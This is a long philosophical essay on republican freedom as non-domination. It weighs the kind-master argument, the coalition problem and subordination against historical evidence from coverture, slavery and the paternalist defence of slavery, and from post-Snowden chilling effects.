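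### Other reasons why a slave might be unfree

The slave in the last row of the table may be unfree because he does not legally own himself and lacks rights that every free person has, rather than because of his master's power. If so, we cannot use his case to draw conclusions about people who have those rights, such as a worker with a powerful employer. Pettit's example of a doorkeeper who can close any door but never does avoids this problem, because the doorkeeper and the person walking through the doors may have the same legal status. But it is less obvious that the doorkeeper makes anyone unfree, and the slave example will not persuade people who doubt it.

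Prisoners create a similar problem for republicans. A prisoner is as clearly unfree as a slave, yet Pettit holds that no one dominates a prisoner serving a sentence under ideal laws. If ordinary judgements about slaves count against defining freedom as non-interference, ordinary judgements about prisoners ought to count against defining it as non-domination.

Goldwater argues that the supposed examples of unfreedom without interference do contain interference. Slavery partly supports this, because officials who return runaways interfere with slaves whether or not their masters are kind. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because we can imagine a slave who does not want to leave and a master who would not send anyone after him. Defenders of non-interference would then have to return to their arguments about combinations of options and the probability of interference.

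They could also say that a kind master reduces the value of his slave's freedom but not its amount. People value freedom partly because it lets them make plans and contributes to their self-respect and their standing as citizens. A freedom that depends on someone's permission is worth less in both ways. But if the permission is certain to continue, the slave can plan as well as anyone else, and only the damage to his standing remains. On this view, having a perfectly reliable master is wrong mainly because the slave ranks below him.

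### Subordination

Kolodny thinks the real problem is rank. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the book that Pettit answers in *Domination and Subordination*, he argues that everyone has a claim against being ranked below another person in a social hierarchy. He suggests that our dislike of inferiority is a legacy of the pecking orders of other social animals, transformed by symbols and self-consciousness. One person's power over another can produce this subordination, but so can unequal power over third parties, or an unjustified difference in the respect and courtesy people receive.

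Not every inequality of this kind is objectionable. Kolodny holds that an inequality matters less if it is brief, affects only a few areas of life, is easy to escape, or is between people who are equals in some deeper way. A tennis coach can order a pupil about for an hour without making the pupil an inferior. Slavery and caste are the extreme cases because none of these conditions applies to them.

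Pettit emphasises that subordination, unlike domination, depends on what people think and feel. He borrows Kolodny's characters Hyman and Loman, and supposes that Hyman has power over Loman. This power becomes subordination if Hyman uses it, if he welcomes or exploits it, or if Loman submits to it. Submission includes fearing that Hyman will use his power and feeling grateful when he doesn't. Pettit infers that either man could end the subordination without any change in the law. Hyman could refuse to use or endorse his power, or Loman could treat it with indifference or defiance. Hyman would still dominate Loman, because he would still have the power. Similarly, Pettit thinks that Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, could end his wife Nora's subordination by being entirely goodwilled towards her.

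Goodwill may not be enough even to end subordination. If gratitude for not using a power is a form of submission, as Kolodny holds, then a kind master whose slave is grateful still has a subordinate. Hyman and Loman would both have to change their attitudes to end it. Pettit's comparison holds in a weaker form, because two people could in principle end the subordination together while the law still allowed one of them to do as he liked with the other.

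The comparison also affects who is to blame. If Loman can end his subordination by refusing to submit, it seems he ought to cultivate defiance and is partly to blame if he fails, which is a harsh thing to say to a slave. Republicans can avoid saying it because, on their view, nothing the slave thinks or feels could free him. He needs laws that take away his master's power. Pettit compares such laws to antibodies, which make a person immune to a disease simply by being in the blood, whether or not the person knows about them. Kolodny also wants the state to protect employees and combat caste, but for him the law is one of several means of changing how people relate to each other.

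Kolodny applies his account to governments too. He thinks it makes no sense to rank a person below an organisation, so a state or company cannot subordinate anyone, though the people who run it can. Officials avoid subordinating citizens if they have impersonal reasons for holding and using power, such as the public good, if their decisions also apply to themselves, if they answer to the citizens, and if all citizens have an equal opportunity to influence them.

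Pettit asks whether these conditions must be forced on officials or whether officials can simply choose to observe them. Kolodny doesn't make this clear, and he leaves open whether equal influence is necessary at all. But in one passage he says that equal influence can rest on the disposition of people with greater power to respect it. On that reading, a small group of conscientious rulers could avoid subordinating anyone by restraining themselves. They would still dominate everyone, because they could stop restraining themselves whenever they liked.

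Domination and subordination can each occur without the other. Someone who never discovers that a neighbour had unchecked power over him was dominated but not subordinated, while a person can be subordinated without being dominated if the law protects him perfectly but everyone treats him as an inferior. Pettit concludes that these are separate complaints, and quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". This is sensible, but it weakens the argument from the kind master. If slavery is wrong for several reasons, our certainty that the slave is unfree cannot by itself show that his master's unused power is the reason. A case without the other wrongs, such as the doorkeeper, is better evidence for step 5, but the republican judgement about that case is more open to dispute.

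Kolodny also shares Simpson's objection that if an unused power takes away freedom, no one could ever be free.

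## Whether anyone can avoid depending on other people's goodwill

Simpson starts with the kind master and divides his power among three people. None of the three is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two could do it together. One wants to interfere and asks the others for help, but both refuse because they are benevolent. Simpson thinks it is clear that each of the two who refuse dominates the slave, because the slave would suffer interference as soon as either changed his mind. The hostile master does not dominate the slave, because he cannot interfere without help.

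Now suppose that all three masters are benevolent. Two of them would have to change their minds before anyone could interfere, but Simpson uses Pettit's own reasons to argue that the slave is still unfree. The slave would be wise to flatter all three, and Pettit holds that nobody who depends on flattery is free. Only goodwill restrains the masters, so their power also has no external check.

Simpson's example comes from rural India, where, within living memory, villagers lynched Dalits (whom the caste system treated as untouchable) for taking water from a well that upper castes also used. A strong young Dalit with a knife could fight off any one attacker. But if an angry Brahmin looks for help attacking him, the young man depends on every bystander to refuse. Suppose that everyone in the village comes to reject caste, and the young man draws water without thinking about danger. Only the villagers'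 moral convictions have changed. Simpson argues that if a master's conscience cannot make his slave free, the villagers' consciences cannot make the Dalit free either.

The same reasoning applies to everyone who lives among other people. Hobbes observed that even the weakest can kill the strongest "by confederacy with others", so kings and generals are vulnerable too. The police cannot solve the problem, because they could also band together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keith Dowding had already named this the coalition problem in 2011. If republicans cannot solve it, domination is unavoidable in social life, and it makes little sense to complain of it as an injustice.

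### The people's power over the state

Republicans could answer that domination requires a single agent who can decide whether to interfere. Simpson borrows a test from Kolodny in which a person has this power if the interference would happen once they decided on it, with everyone else's intentions unchanged. When one of the three masters is hostile, a decision by either of the others would be enough to bring about interference. When all three are benevolent, no single master's decision would be enough, so by this test nobody dominates the slave.

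Simpson replies that this answer would deprive republicans of their defence of the state. Republicans say that citizens escape domination by their government because the people can resist it, in the last resort by revolution. No citizen can carry out a revolution alone, so by Kolodny's test nobody has the power to control the government, and the government dominates everyone. For the republican defence to work, the people must hold this power jointly. Simpson compares them to holidaymakers on a beach who can save a drowning swimmer by forming a chain. Together they have the power to save him even before they link arms, though none of them has it alone. But if groups can have powers of this kind, the three benevolent masters have one over the slave and your fellow citizens have one over you, so you are dominated either by the state or by the people who control it.

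An equal say in what the group does would not help. If a gang attacks one of its own members, he has no control over the attack, even if he had as much influence on the gang as anyone else. Simpson asks whether social norms could protect people without anyone deciding to protect them. He thinks disapproval alone deters too few thieves and murderers, so people have to impose real penalties, and everyone then depends on their willingness to do so. He adds that "perhaps machines may become sources of unintentional protection", but that people cannot.

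Kolodny reaches the same conclusion from two features of the republican view that *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi 2025) explains. Any kind of agent can dominate, and an agent can dominate without using its power. Kolodny thinks you would plausibly suffer interference if every other will, individual or collective, turned against you, in which case you can never escape domination. His own theory avoids this result because he denies that a group can subordinate anyone.

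### What a group must know before it has a power

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, concede to Simpson that self-restraint would not end domination, and that the people can have the power to resist an unconstitutional government before they have organised to use it. But they deny that every collection of people has the powers its members could have if they organised.

Their example is a woman who runs through a park every evening. Any two people who live near her route could attack her successfully, but one alone could not, because she would escape and report him. If 200 people live there, they make up 19,900 pairs, and by Simpson's reasoning every pair dominates her. Lovett and Pettit suppose that both people in a randomly chosen pair want to attack her and are willing to do it together. The pair still can't, because neither knows what the other wants. Each must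 know that the other wants to attack her, and that the other knows they want to as well. They also need a plan that is obvious to both, including a time and a place. Finding a partner is risky, because in a reasonably healthy society someone who suggests such an attack is likely to end up isolated. If two people do find each other, they have become a gang, and the runner needs the law to protect her from it.

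A group can satisfy these conditions without ever holding a meeting. Lovett and Pettit imagine a Black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The café isn't formally reserved for whites, but all the other customers are white. They all know that if one of them tells the newcomer to leave, the others won't object and will help if force is necessary. These customers dominate the newcomer even if they leave the newcomer alone. Lovett and Pettit call them a capable team, whereas the runner's neighbours are only a potential one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar comparison between a professor, whose students could in principle chase her out of the classroom, and a homeless man who enters an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. A diner who tried to remove the man could expect help from the staff and other diners, but a student who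 tried to chase out the professor could not expect anyone to join in.

Pettit distinguishes between power that someone has now and power that someone might acquire, and he applies this distinction to groups. The café's customers need only decide to throw the newcomer out, so they already dominate. Two of the runner's neighbours may one day be able to attack her, but a random pair cannot do so now, and she should worry about the danger only in proportion to its likelihood. Pettit rejects Kolodny's inference from what would happen if every will turned against you, because those wills do not belong to any agent that now has power over you.

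Pettit holds that dominators must be aware of their power, and he accepts an odd consequence of this rule. If everyone in a café would gladly help to throw you out, but each person believes that the others are tolerant, they do not dominate you. Kolodny objects that such ignorance is hardly an external constraint, and that the truth is likely to come out. Pettit considers the first point irrelevant. He grants the second, but thinks it shows only that domination is likely to begin. Your freedom could end suddenly if one insult shouted in temper revealed to everyone in the room what the others think.

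### Small groups and large ones

Lovett and Pettit say that Simpson has left out the facts that matter about his three masters. If the masters would know at once that they shared a wish to interfere, and would know how to act on it, they dominate the slave even while all of them are kind. Otherwise, they only have the potential to dominate him. Lovett and Pettit admit that three people could easily acquire the knowledge they lack, and that the slave may therefore have good reason to fear or defer to them. But they say he has reason to fear the likelihood that the masters will gain a power, while the eyeball test applies only to a power that someone already has. They compare the test to checking whether a child has recovered from measles by seeing whether the spots have gone, which is useful only if the child had measles in the first place.

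This defence creates two problems for the theory. The masters might need only a two-minute conversation to activate their power, and the slave has good reason to flatter all of them to prevent it, yet the theory implies that they do not dominate him. The defence also makes his position depend on probability, which is how defenders of non-interference already wanted to assess it. Republicans would do better to say that such masters already dominate him to a considerable degree, because Pettit's definition requires only that a capacity be more or less ready for use, and a power that two people could activate in a short conversation is nearly ready.

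Groups would then dominate to different degrees, depending on how easily their members can combine. Strangers in a large city have little of this power over one another, whereas a family, a village or a small ruling circle may have a great deal. The Dalit in the reformed village is a difficult case because his neighbours know each other well and know from old custom how such an attack is done. If enough of them changed their minds, they might quickly discover that they agreed.

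Simpson remarks that readers in rich and stable countries rarely see people gang up on someone, so they find it hard to imagine how easily it can happen. He calls it "a triumph of governance" when such violence is unlikely, but thinks republicans cannot count this as a gain in freedom, since they hold that people can be dominated even when interference is unlikely. Lovett and Pettit quote the remark with approval but do count this as a gain in freedom, because they think good government makes it harder for people to combine and so leaves fewer groups with the power to interfere.

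### Plan-making and plan-taking groups

Lovett and Pettit still have to explain how the people can control the state without being able to persecute anyone they choose. They say that in a healthy democracy everyone knows that protesters against an unconstitutional government will find support. Civic groups have ways of organising resistance, and people remember earlier successful protests. Nothing similar prepares them to attack a random person, and the norms that make them defend the constitution would turn them against anyone who proposed such an attack. This does not hold everywhere, because some governments intimidate their citizens and some populations care too little about politics to resist.

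Pettit now explains this by distinguishing groups that make plans from groups that only take them. A local council makes plans, because it can consider any danger to the public, on the roads or in the schools, and decide what to do. The lifeguards it hires for the beach take plans, because they have set responses to a limited number of emergencies, such as a swimmer with cramp in deep water. Pettit thinks a state is a plan-making group and the people are a plan-taking one. The constitution gives the people ways to elect representatives and challenge officials, but no procedure for picking on one citizen. Similarly, drivers avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no joint plan for attacking cyclists.

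Kolodny objects that the people would not need such a plan, because they could just stop checking the government and let it do the harm. In a later draft, Pettit replies that the people can control how the state is checked, but not whether it is checked, because they have no plan for all stopping together. He finds the same mistake in Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century writer. La Boétie argued that a despot's subjects keep him in power by obeying and paying taxes, so they must be able to bring him down by stopping. Subjects usually can't do this, because no one can count on the rest to stop as well.

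Set plans protect some people better than others. Pettit himself says that lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, so the protection depends heavily on what the plans allow. An election is also a set plan, and a hostile majority can use it to choose a government that will mistreat a recognisable minority. Pettit relies on independent courts and the rule of law to prevent this. But he accepts that the people might use their democratic procedures to change the constitution in ways it does not permit, as Americans did in 1787, and might then leave some group unprotected. He classes this as a power they might acquire. Members of a small, unpopular minority have more reason to worry about it than the average citizen does.

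### Domination and rank

Republicans could also solve the coalition problem by denying that people of equal standing can dominate one another. Icardi recommends Gädeke's account, on which power is domination only if it rests on laws or norms that favour some people over others. By that standard the white customers dominate the Black newcomer, but a random pair of neighbours does not dominate the runner. In *Systemic domination, social institutions and the coalition problem*, Sandven (2020) also uses the problem to argue for a systemic account.

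Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, replies that Gädeke's theory escapes his criticism because it is really a theory of social hierarchy. If exposure to another person's power is objectionable only when it expresses a difference in status, then status matters, not the exposure itself. Republicans may find it hard to avoid his conclusion entirely. MacRae points out in *Does domination require unequal power?* that if people with equal power can dominate each other, it no longer makes sense to describe domination as mastery or subordination. The runner's neighbours are in much the same position as she is, since any of them could be the next victim. This may be why it sounds wrong to call them her masters, and it suggests that inequality is at least part of what is wrong with having a master.

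### Civic virtue

Simpson concludes that republicans should stop requiring an external check. If freedom is possible at all, people must be able to be free even when only conscience restrains some of those who could harm them. Freedom then depends on civic virtue, the disposition of citizens and leaders to act fairly in public life and to refrain from wrongful interference. Simpson thinks this restores an older republican belief. He cites Skinner's contrast between Hume, who trusted the machinery of government, and Machiavelli and Montesquieu, who thought that the spirit of the rulers and the people mattered more. Simpson thinks Pettit has abandoned the tradition he set out to revive by insisting that institutions alone must secure freedom.

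Simpson is right that republicans rely on virtue. In Lovett and Pettit's own example, asking a neighbour to join an attack on the runner is risky only because most neighbours would be appalled. The people can restrain a government only if enough of them care what it does. But it doesn't follow that the kind master's slave is free. Each of the runner's neighbours is checked externally by the decency of the others, which doesn't depend on that neighbour's own goodwill, so no single neighbour can remove her protection by having a change of heart.

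Simpson could answer that they might all have one, and that republicans are not entitled to dismiss this as unlikely. But no one can decide that they all will, whereas the kind master can decide this evening to lock the gate. The difference shrinks as fewer people have to agree, and it disappears for a ruler who needs nobody's agreement because machines carry out every order.

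## Wives under coverture and slaves under paternalist masters

Kind masters have existed in history as well as in philosophers' examples. English and American law once gave every husband wide powers over his wife, and the law of the American South gave slaveholders far greater powers over their slaves. Defenders of both arrangements argued that affection, self-interest and public opinion kept these powers from doing harm. Enough evidence survives about marriages, court cases and slave sales to test that argument.

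### What coverture did

Coverture was the rule that merged a wife's legal person in her husband's. Blackstone wrote that a woman's legal existence is "suspended during the marriage" in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), a textbook that lawyers on both sides of the Atlantic relied on. He derived most of the other rules about marriage from this one. Husband and wife could not make a contract with each other, because a man cannot contract with himself. A wife needed her husband's agreement to sue anyone who injured her. Her money and movable goods became his outright, and he collected the rents from her land while the marriage lasted.

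A husband also had power over his wife's body. Under what Blackstone called the old law, he could beat her moderately, as he could his servants or children, because he had to answer for her misbehaviour. Lawyers began to doubt this power in the seventeenth century, but the courts still let a husband confine his wife if she misbehaved badly. In return, he had to supply her with necessaries and pay any debts she ran up for them, but anything more was his choice. Blackstone concluded that the law restricted a wife mostly for her own good, and he called the female sex a great "favourite" of English law.

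According to the National Constitution Center's introduction to Blackstone's text, Blackstone selected from older practices in a way that narrowed wives' rights, and American writers copied his version into their own legal treatises. In *Woman as a Force in History*, Beard (1946) pointed out that students who learned law from him could neglect equity, a separate body of rules that softened coverture for the rich. Before his daughter married, a wealthy father could transfer property to trustees for her "separate use", and the Court of Chancery would stop her husband from controlling it. From the late eighteenth century, lawyers often added a clause that prevented the wife from selling the property or spending its income in advance, so that her husband could not coax or bully her into handing it over.

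These trusts protected a wife's income whether or not her husband was kind. But they often did so by restricting her own control as well as his, and they did not limit his rights over her children and movements. Most families could not afford them.

### Wollstonecraft, Mill and Nora

Mary Wollstonecraft, who had known Richard Price as a friend and mentor, objected to the dependence itself. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), she wrote that a wife must not depend on her husband's bounty for her living during his life or for her support after his death. This objection applies to a generous husband as much as to a mean one, because either can stop the bounty whenever he likes.

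After the writer Caroline Norton and her husband separated in 1836, he took away their three sons, and she had no legal right to see them. He later agreed in writing to pay her an allowance. When he stopped paying it in full in the 1850s, she learned that the agreement did not bind him, because a man could not make a contract with his wife.

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill made two arguments against the power of husbands. The first was that laws have to be adapted to bad men, since nobody tests a man's character before letting him marry, though Mill accepted that there may be great happiness and affection under the absolute government of a good man. The second argument would apply even if every husband were good. Mill asked what citizen of a free country would give up his freedom in exchange for good and skilful administration. He thought that running their own affairs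 compensates people for running them badly, and that women feel this as strongly as men do. This argument appeals to what people want, so it has less force against someone who would sincerely rather be looked after.

In Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* (1879), Torvald seems to be a kind husband. He adores his wife Nora and lets her do nearly anything, though he forbids her to eat macaroons. Years earlier, when he was dangerously ill, she borrowed money to take him to Italy. A wife could not borrow without her husband's consent, so she did it secretly and forged her father's signature. When Torvald finds out, he tells her she is no longer fit to bring up their children. Then a letter arrives that removes any danger of scandal, and he forgives her at once, but she leaves him.

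In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, Torvald's rage lasts only a few minutes, but it shows Nora what he could have done to her at any time. The plot is therefore mainly evidence about the risk that a husband will use his power. Pettit imagines an entirely goodwilled Torvald, who would never have frightened Nora but would still have had that power over her.

### Divorce without the other spouse's consent

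Coverture ended piece by piece. Mississippi passed an early married women's property act in 1839, which dealt mostly with keeping husbands' creditors from seizing slaves that wives owned. The British Parliament let wives keep their earnings in 1870 and their other property in 1882, and in 1891 an English court ruled that a husband could not imprison his wife. Leaving a marriage remained difficult. In much of the United States, until about 1970, someone who wanted a divorce had to prove their spouse had done wrong or persuade the spouse to agree.

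In 1969, California passed a law allowing unilateral divorce, which requires neither proof of fault nor the other spouse's consent, and many other states followed. The economists Stevenson and Wolfers, in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006), treated the reforms in 36 states and the District of Columbia as 37 natural experiments. They compared changes in these places with changes over the same years in places that reformed later or not at all.

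Female suicide fell by 8 to 10 per cent on average over the twenty years after a reform, and by 16 to 19 per cent in the longer run. The fall appeared only after the law changed. It occurred mainly among women aged 25 to 65, and not teenagers, which makes it more likely that marriage law was the cause. Stevenson and Wolfers found no clear effect on men. When they allowed for a separate long-term trend in each state, the estimates for women became slightly smaller and too imprecise to rule out that the reforms had no effect.

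Their evidence on domestic violence comes from household surveys in 1976 and 1985. The share of husbands who had been violent towards their wives in the past year fell by 1.7 percentage points in states that had reformed and rose by 2.5 points in the others. The difference is about a third of the average rate of 11.7 per cent. This evidence is weaker because 31 states had already changed their laws by the first survey, and the surveys covered only couples still living together. Murders of women by their partners fell by about 10 per cent, but this decline may have begun before the reforms.

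Divorce rates rose only slightly, and the rise did not last. Stevenson and Wolfers therefore think many people treated their spouses better because the spouses could now leave, even if they never did. Being able to leave seems to have protected wives who stayed, much as a husband's power over his wife can make her cautious even if he never uses it.

These results are about harm, so someone who defines freedom as non-interference can welcome them as much as a republican can. A wife whose husband had never mistreated her, and never would, does not affect the figures. Republicans would say the reform made her freer too, at least if she had enough money to live on her own.

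### The paternalist defence of slavery

Southern defenders of slavery made a bolder claim than Blackstone. George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, argued in *Cannibals All!* (1857) that Northern employers were the crueller masters, because they used workers' labour but owed them nothing in illness or old age. A slaveholder, he said, had to support his slaves from birth to death, and both affection and self-interest encouraged him to do it well. Fitzhugh called Southern slaves the happiest people in the world and, in some sense, the freest. He thought dependence suited the weak, whatever their race, and did not share the republican ideal of independence. He believed that women, like children, had only a right to protection, which came with a duty to obey.

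James Henry Hammond, a planter from South Carolina, told the US Senate in 1858 that slaves were "hired for life and well compensated", and that Northern employers hired people by the day and did not look after them. Republican theorists can agree that a worker who must accept any terms or starve is at his employer's mercy, but that is a reason to protect the worker, not to let someone own him.

Southern judges were more candid about what ownership required. In 1829 the North Carolina Supreme Court heard the appeal of John Mann, who had hired a slave named Lydia from her owner. Murray's *State v. Mann* recounts that Mann whipped Lydia for a trifling offence and shot her when she tried to escape. A jury convicted him of assault and battery, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Judge Thomas Ruffin, who owned many slaves himself, wrote that "the power of the master must be absolute"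 to make the slave's submission perfect (quoted in NCpedia's *State v. John Mann*).

Ruffin's reasoning is close to the republican account of slavery, though he drew the opposite conclusion from it. Mann's prosecutors had compared a master to a parent or a teacher. Ruffin replied that parents and teachers have power for the good of a young person who will one day be free, whereas slavery exists for the master's profit. He argued that nobody could convince a slave that he had a moral duty to work for someone else's benefit, so only uncontrolled authority would make him obey. The slave had to know that he could not appeal to anyone against his master. Ruffin said he felt the harshness of this as deeply as any man.

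A master's power had some legal limits. Statutes forbade certain acts, and in *State v. Reed* (1823) a North Carolina judge had denied that masters had absolute power over their slaves' lives. Otherwise Ruffin relied on the owner's financial interest, the affection between people who had grown up together, and the community's disgust at cruelty. He believed these were already making slavery milder. Fitzhugh and Hammond relied on the same safeguards, and Ruffin's ruling prevented the courts from stepping in when those safeguards failed.

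The historian Eugene Genovese gave the best-known account of this paternalism in *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974). In his account, masters needed to discipline their slaves and justify exploiting them, so they presented slavery as an exchange of protection for labour and obedience. He did not mean that masters were kind. Slaves used the idea of an exchange to claim customary favours, such as a garden plot or a free Sunday, as things their masters owed them. Genovese thought this won them some real concessions but weakened them as a group by tying each slave to a particular master.

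*Articles Sell Best Singly* (Russell 1996) describes the main objections to Genovese's account. Herbert Gutman complained that Genovese cited masters who went to great lengths to keep families together, instead of studying how often sales and the division of estates broke families up. Michael Tadman did study this and concluded that masters separated families so often that slaves could not have believed in an exchange of duties. Genovese may still be right that slaves could win concessions from an owner who had known them for years, but they could not count on the next owner or a creditor to respect those concessions.

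### Death, debt and a change of mind

Tadman (1977), in *Speculators and Slaves in the Old South*, estimated the risk of sale for slaves in the Upper South, the older slave states such as Virginia and Maryland that supplied labour to the new cotton regions. Owners sold at least 54 per cent of the slave children there who were under ten in 1820 and lived until 1860. The chief motive was profit, since the trade was far too large for debt or troublesome slaves to explain most of it.

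Tadman calculated from traders' account books that at least 43 per cent of the slaves sold to the cotton states lost a husband, wife, parent or child through the sale. The books list many mothers sold with their children but without a father, and part of the figure rests on Tadman's assumption that traders took away about as many fathers whose families stayed behind. He also found that it was usually the owner who separated a family, by selling to the trader, although Southerners liked to blame the trader.

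In later work that Russell summarises, Tadman estimated that sales and other decisions by masters broke up about one in three slave marriages in the Upper South and separated about half of all children under fourteen from their parents. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman had earlier estimated that moves between regions broke up only 2 per cent of the marriages of the slaves involved. But they relied on sales in New Orleans, where traders sold unusually few women and children, and they greatly underestimated how many slaves moved through the trade rather than with their owners.

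Even if a master never sold anyone, his slaves could be sold after he died, perhaps to pay his debts. Russell found that courts conducted about half of all slave sales in South Carolina, mostly to settle debts or divide estates. Courts sold 52 per cent of the slaves one at a time, compared with 19 per cent at local commercial sales. Selling relatives one at a time did not always divide a family, because one buyer might buy several of them. Tadman had considered court sales less destructive than others, and in his sample of Charleston auctions, 45 per cent of slaves were in groups of father, mother and children. Russell used court officials' sale books and Tadman used auctioneers' lists from one city, which may explain some of the difference.

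The law could penalise an official for being kind. In an 1830 case, the administrator of a dead man's estate had sold four brothers together, the oldest perhaps eight. The heirs sued, arguing that the boys would have fetched more separately. Ruffin upheld the sale because the price was high enough, but warned that "the articles sell best, singly", and that an executor must not "indulge his charities at the expense of others". A kind master's heirs could therefore insist on sales he had refused to make. Only three of the fifteen slave states had laws to keep mothers and young children together, and two of those laws allowed explicit exceptions.

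In the 1840s Hammond offered a neighbour $15,000 for 59 slaves, which he reckoned was 10 per cent less than they would bring if sold separately. He added that only a monster or a slave trader would think of separating the families. According to Tadman, Hammond himself took part in many such separations.

Some owners stopped being kind without any pressure from creditors or heirs. *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, An American Slave* (1845) describes this change in Sophia Auld, Douglass's mistress in Baltimore. When he came to live with her at about eight, she had worked as a weaver and had never had a slave under her control. Cringing seemed to disturb her, and she did not think it rude for a slave to look her in the face. She began to teach him to read, until her husband forbade it, saying that a slave who could read would become unmanageable. Douglass thought that "the fatal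 poison of irresponsible power" then turned her good temper to rage.

Sophia Auld's kindness was insecure. Her husband could overrule her because she was his wife. Power also changed her, so her character when she first met Douglass was a poor guide to how she would treat him later.

Douglass also saw that neighbours' opinions restrained some slave owners but not all. Slaves in Baltimore ate better than those on plantations and suffered less cruelty, because few owners wanted to be known as cruel. But across the street from Douglass, a Mrs Hamilton whipped two half-starved slaves, one of them about fourteen, almost every hour of the day.

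Owners could be thought kind for small concessions. Douglass's mother worked in the fields twelve miles from where he lived as a small child, and could visit him only by walking there at night. Slaves who were not in the field at sunrise were whipped unless they had permission to be late. Masters seldom gave this permission, and Douglass writes that one who did earned "the proud name of being a kind master".

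When his legal owner died, Douglass had to leave Baltimore so that appraisers could value him along with the livestock and the other slaves. The owner's daughter, by his own account, inherited him and sent him back to the Aulds, though a different heir might have sold him to a trader.

### Kindness that lasted

Nearly all of this evidence is about kindness that ended or was never very great. It strongly supports Algernon Sidney's warning about a good king's heirs. But Carter and Shnayderman could accept every figure, because they hold that a slave whose master may die in debt already has less freedom. Historical evidence that people are unfree even while kindness lasts is much harder to find.

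A proposal from 1848 helps to separate the two issues. John Belton O'Neall, a South Carolina judge, wanted the law to attach slaves to their owners' land, so that dividing an estate would no longer break up families. Legislators disliked his ideas and did not adopt this one. It would have reduced masters' power by protecting slaves from one of the things they feared most, but slaves would otherwise have remained as dependent on their masters as before.

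The plantation rules of Hammond's son Edward, which Tadman quotes, are a milder example of the same dependence. The younger Hammond encouraged marriage because he thought it made slaves happier and healthier and increased their number. He gave couples five dollars, or household goods of that value, when they first married. But slaves needed his permission to marry, and if a marriage ended, the partner at fault was severely punished and could not marry again for three years. A couple might live together contentedly and never suffer under these rules, but only with his permission. Defenders of non-interference can reply that requiring permission is already an interference, so even this is not a pure example of unused power.

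During the Civil War, many slaveholders were shocked when servants they had trusted and treated well left them at the first opportunity. This suggests that good treatment was not enough for those servants, but it does not show why. They may have wanted to earn wages, find lost relatives, or get away before their circumstances worsened.

Mill's own marriage comes closer to what the philosophers have in mind. Before he married Harriet Taylor in 1851, he wrote a statement rejecting the powers the law was about to give him over her person and property, and promised never to use them. He said he would have given them up if the law had allowed it. If he kept his promise, as seems likely, a believer in non-interference would say that these powers did her little or no harm. Mill still called them odious, though he was also protesting on behalf of other wives. On the republican view, his promise could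 not make her free, because she had no way to hold him to it. She died in 1858, twenty-four years before Parliament gave English wives control of their own property.

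## Deference, flattery and self-censorship under a master

Harriet Mill probably had nothing to fear from the powers her husband had promised never to use. Most people who live at a master's mercy are less sure of him. Republican writers have long held that such people adapt to their master's wishes even if he never gives an order, by watching what they say, praising what he likes and hiding whatever might annoy him.

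Republicans who point to deference, flattery and self-censorship could mean that dependence makes people servile, that servility is a sign of domination, or that servility is part of what makes domination bad. Each claim could be true without the others. For instance, servility may be among the worst things that can happen to dependent people, even if only some of them become servile.

### Self-censorship in Sallust and Tacitus

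Skinner (2002) takes the idea that dependence breeds servility mainly from two Roman historians, Sallust and Tacitus. People who know they depend on a ruler's goodwill avoid anything he might take as rivalry or reproach. Sallust thought that kings distrust good men more than bad ones, so able people had to hide their abilities. No one could safely disagree when the ruler wanted support. Tacitus describes senators under the emperor Tiberius competing to make the most abject proposals. Even Tiberius, who hated public liberty, was disgusted, and he used to mutter in Greek as he left the Senate about men so ready to be slaves.

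Skinner argues that the senators were less free even though nobody had ordered them to grovel. He compares their situation to explicit threats, which most people agree reduce freedom. Someone who gives in to a threat also considers his options and decides to hold back. If that self-restraint counts as a loss of freedom, Skinner sees no reason to exclude the self-restraint of people who merely know that they depend on someone.

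He also says that the senators were not acting under coercion or threat, which is harder to accept. Tacitus remarks that the priest Lucius Piso died a natural death, which was rare for a man of his rank. Tacitus also wrote that under Domitian, a later emperor, informers had robbed the Romans "even of the interchange of speech" (quoted in The Spectator Australia's *Ancient and modern*, 2022). This is good evidence of how people behave under a murderous ruler, but not of how they behave under a kind one.

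In a footnote, Skinner accepts that we are under no constraint if we know that a ruler will never interfere. Self-censorship therefore cannot explain why the slave of a perfectly reliable master is unfree. Skinner adds that even the slightest chance of interference puts some pressure on us, and suggests that this pressure equals the probability of interference multiplied by the harm we expect from it. By this formula, a master exerts less pressure as he becomes kinder, which is close to what Carter and Kramer believe.

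The writers Skinner studies worried most about the long-term effects of living under a master. Tacitus has a German tribe warn that even wild animals forget their courage in a cage. Sir Thomas Hedley told the House of Commons in 1610 that people whose property the king could take at will would "use little care and industry" and become poor and base-minded. English critics of the crown also thought that a ruler surrounded by flatterers would rarely hear frank advice. This is a problem for kind rulers too, because they have to know what people need in order to help them.

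In Biały and Skinner's interview *Freedom, Silent Power and the Role of an Historian in the Digital Age*, Skinner's modern examples include workers whose employers can dismiss them at will, women who cannot afford to leave their partners, and poor countries that offer a large investor low taxes without being asked. He thinks it is almost unavoidable that people in such positions will try not to give offence.

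### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency. The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the agency had for years collected data from large internet companies. Most people learned of it only then, so researchers could look for effects of knowing about a power separately from effects of the power itself.

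Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism-related terms, such as "dirty bomb", that the Department of Homeland Security tracks on social media. Average monthly views fell 19 per cent, from 2.78 million before the June 2013 disclosures of NSA surveillance to 2.25 million afterwards.

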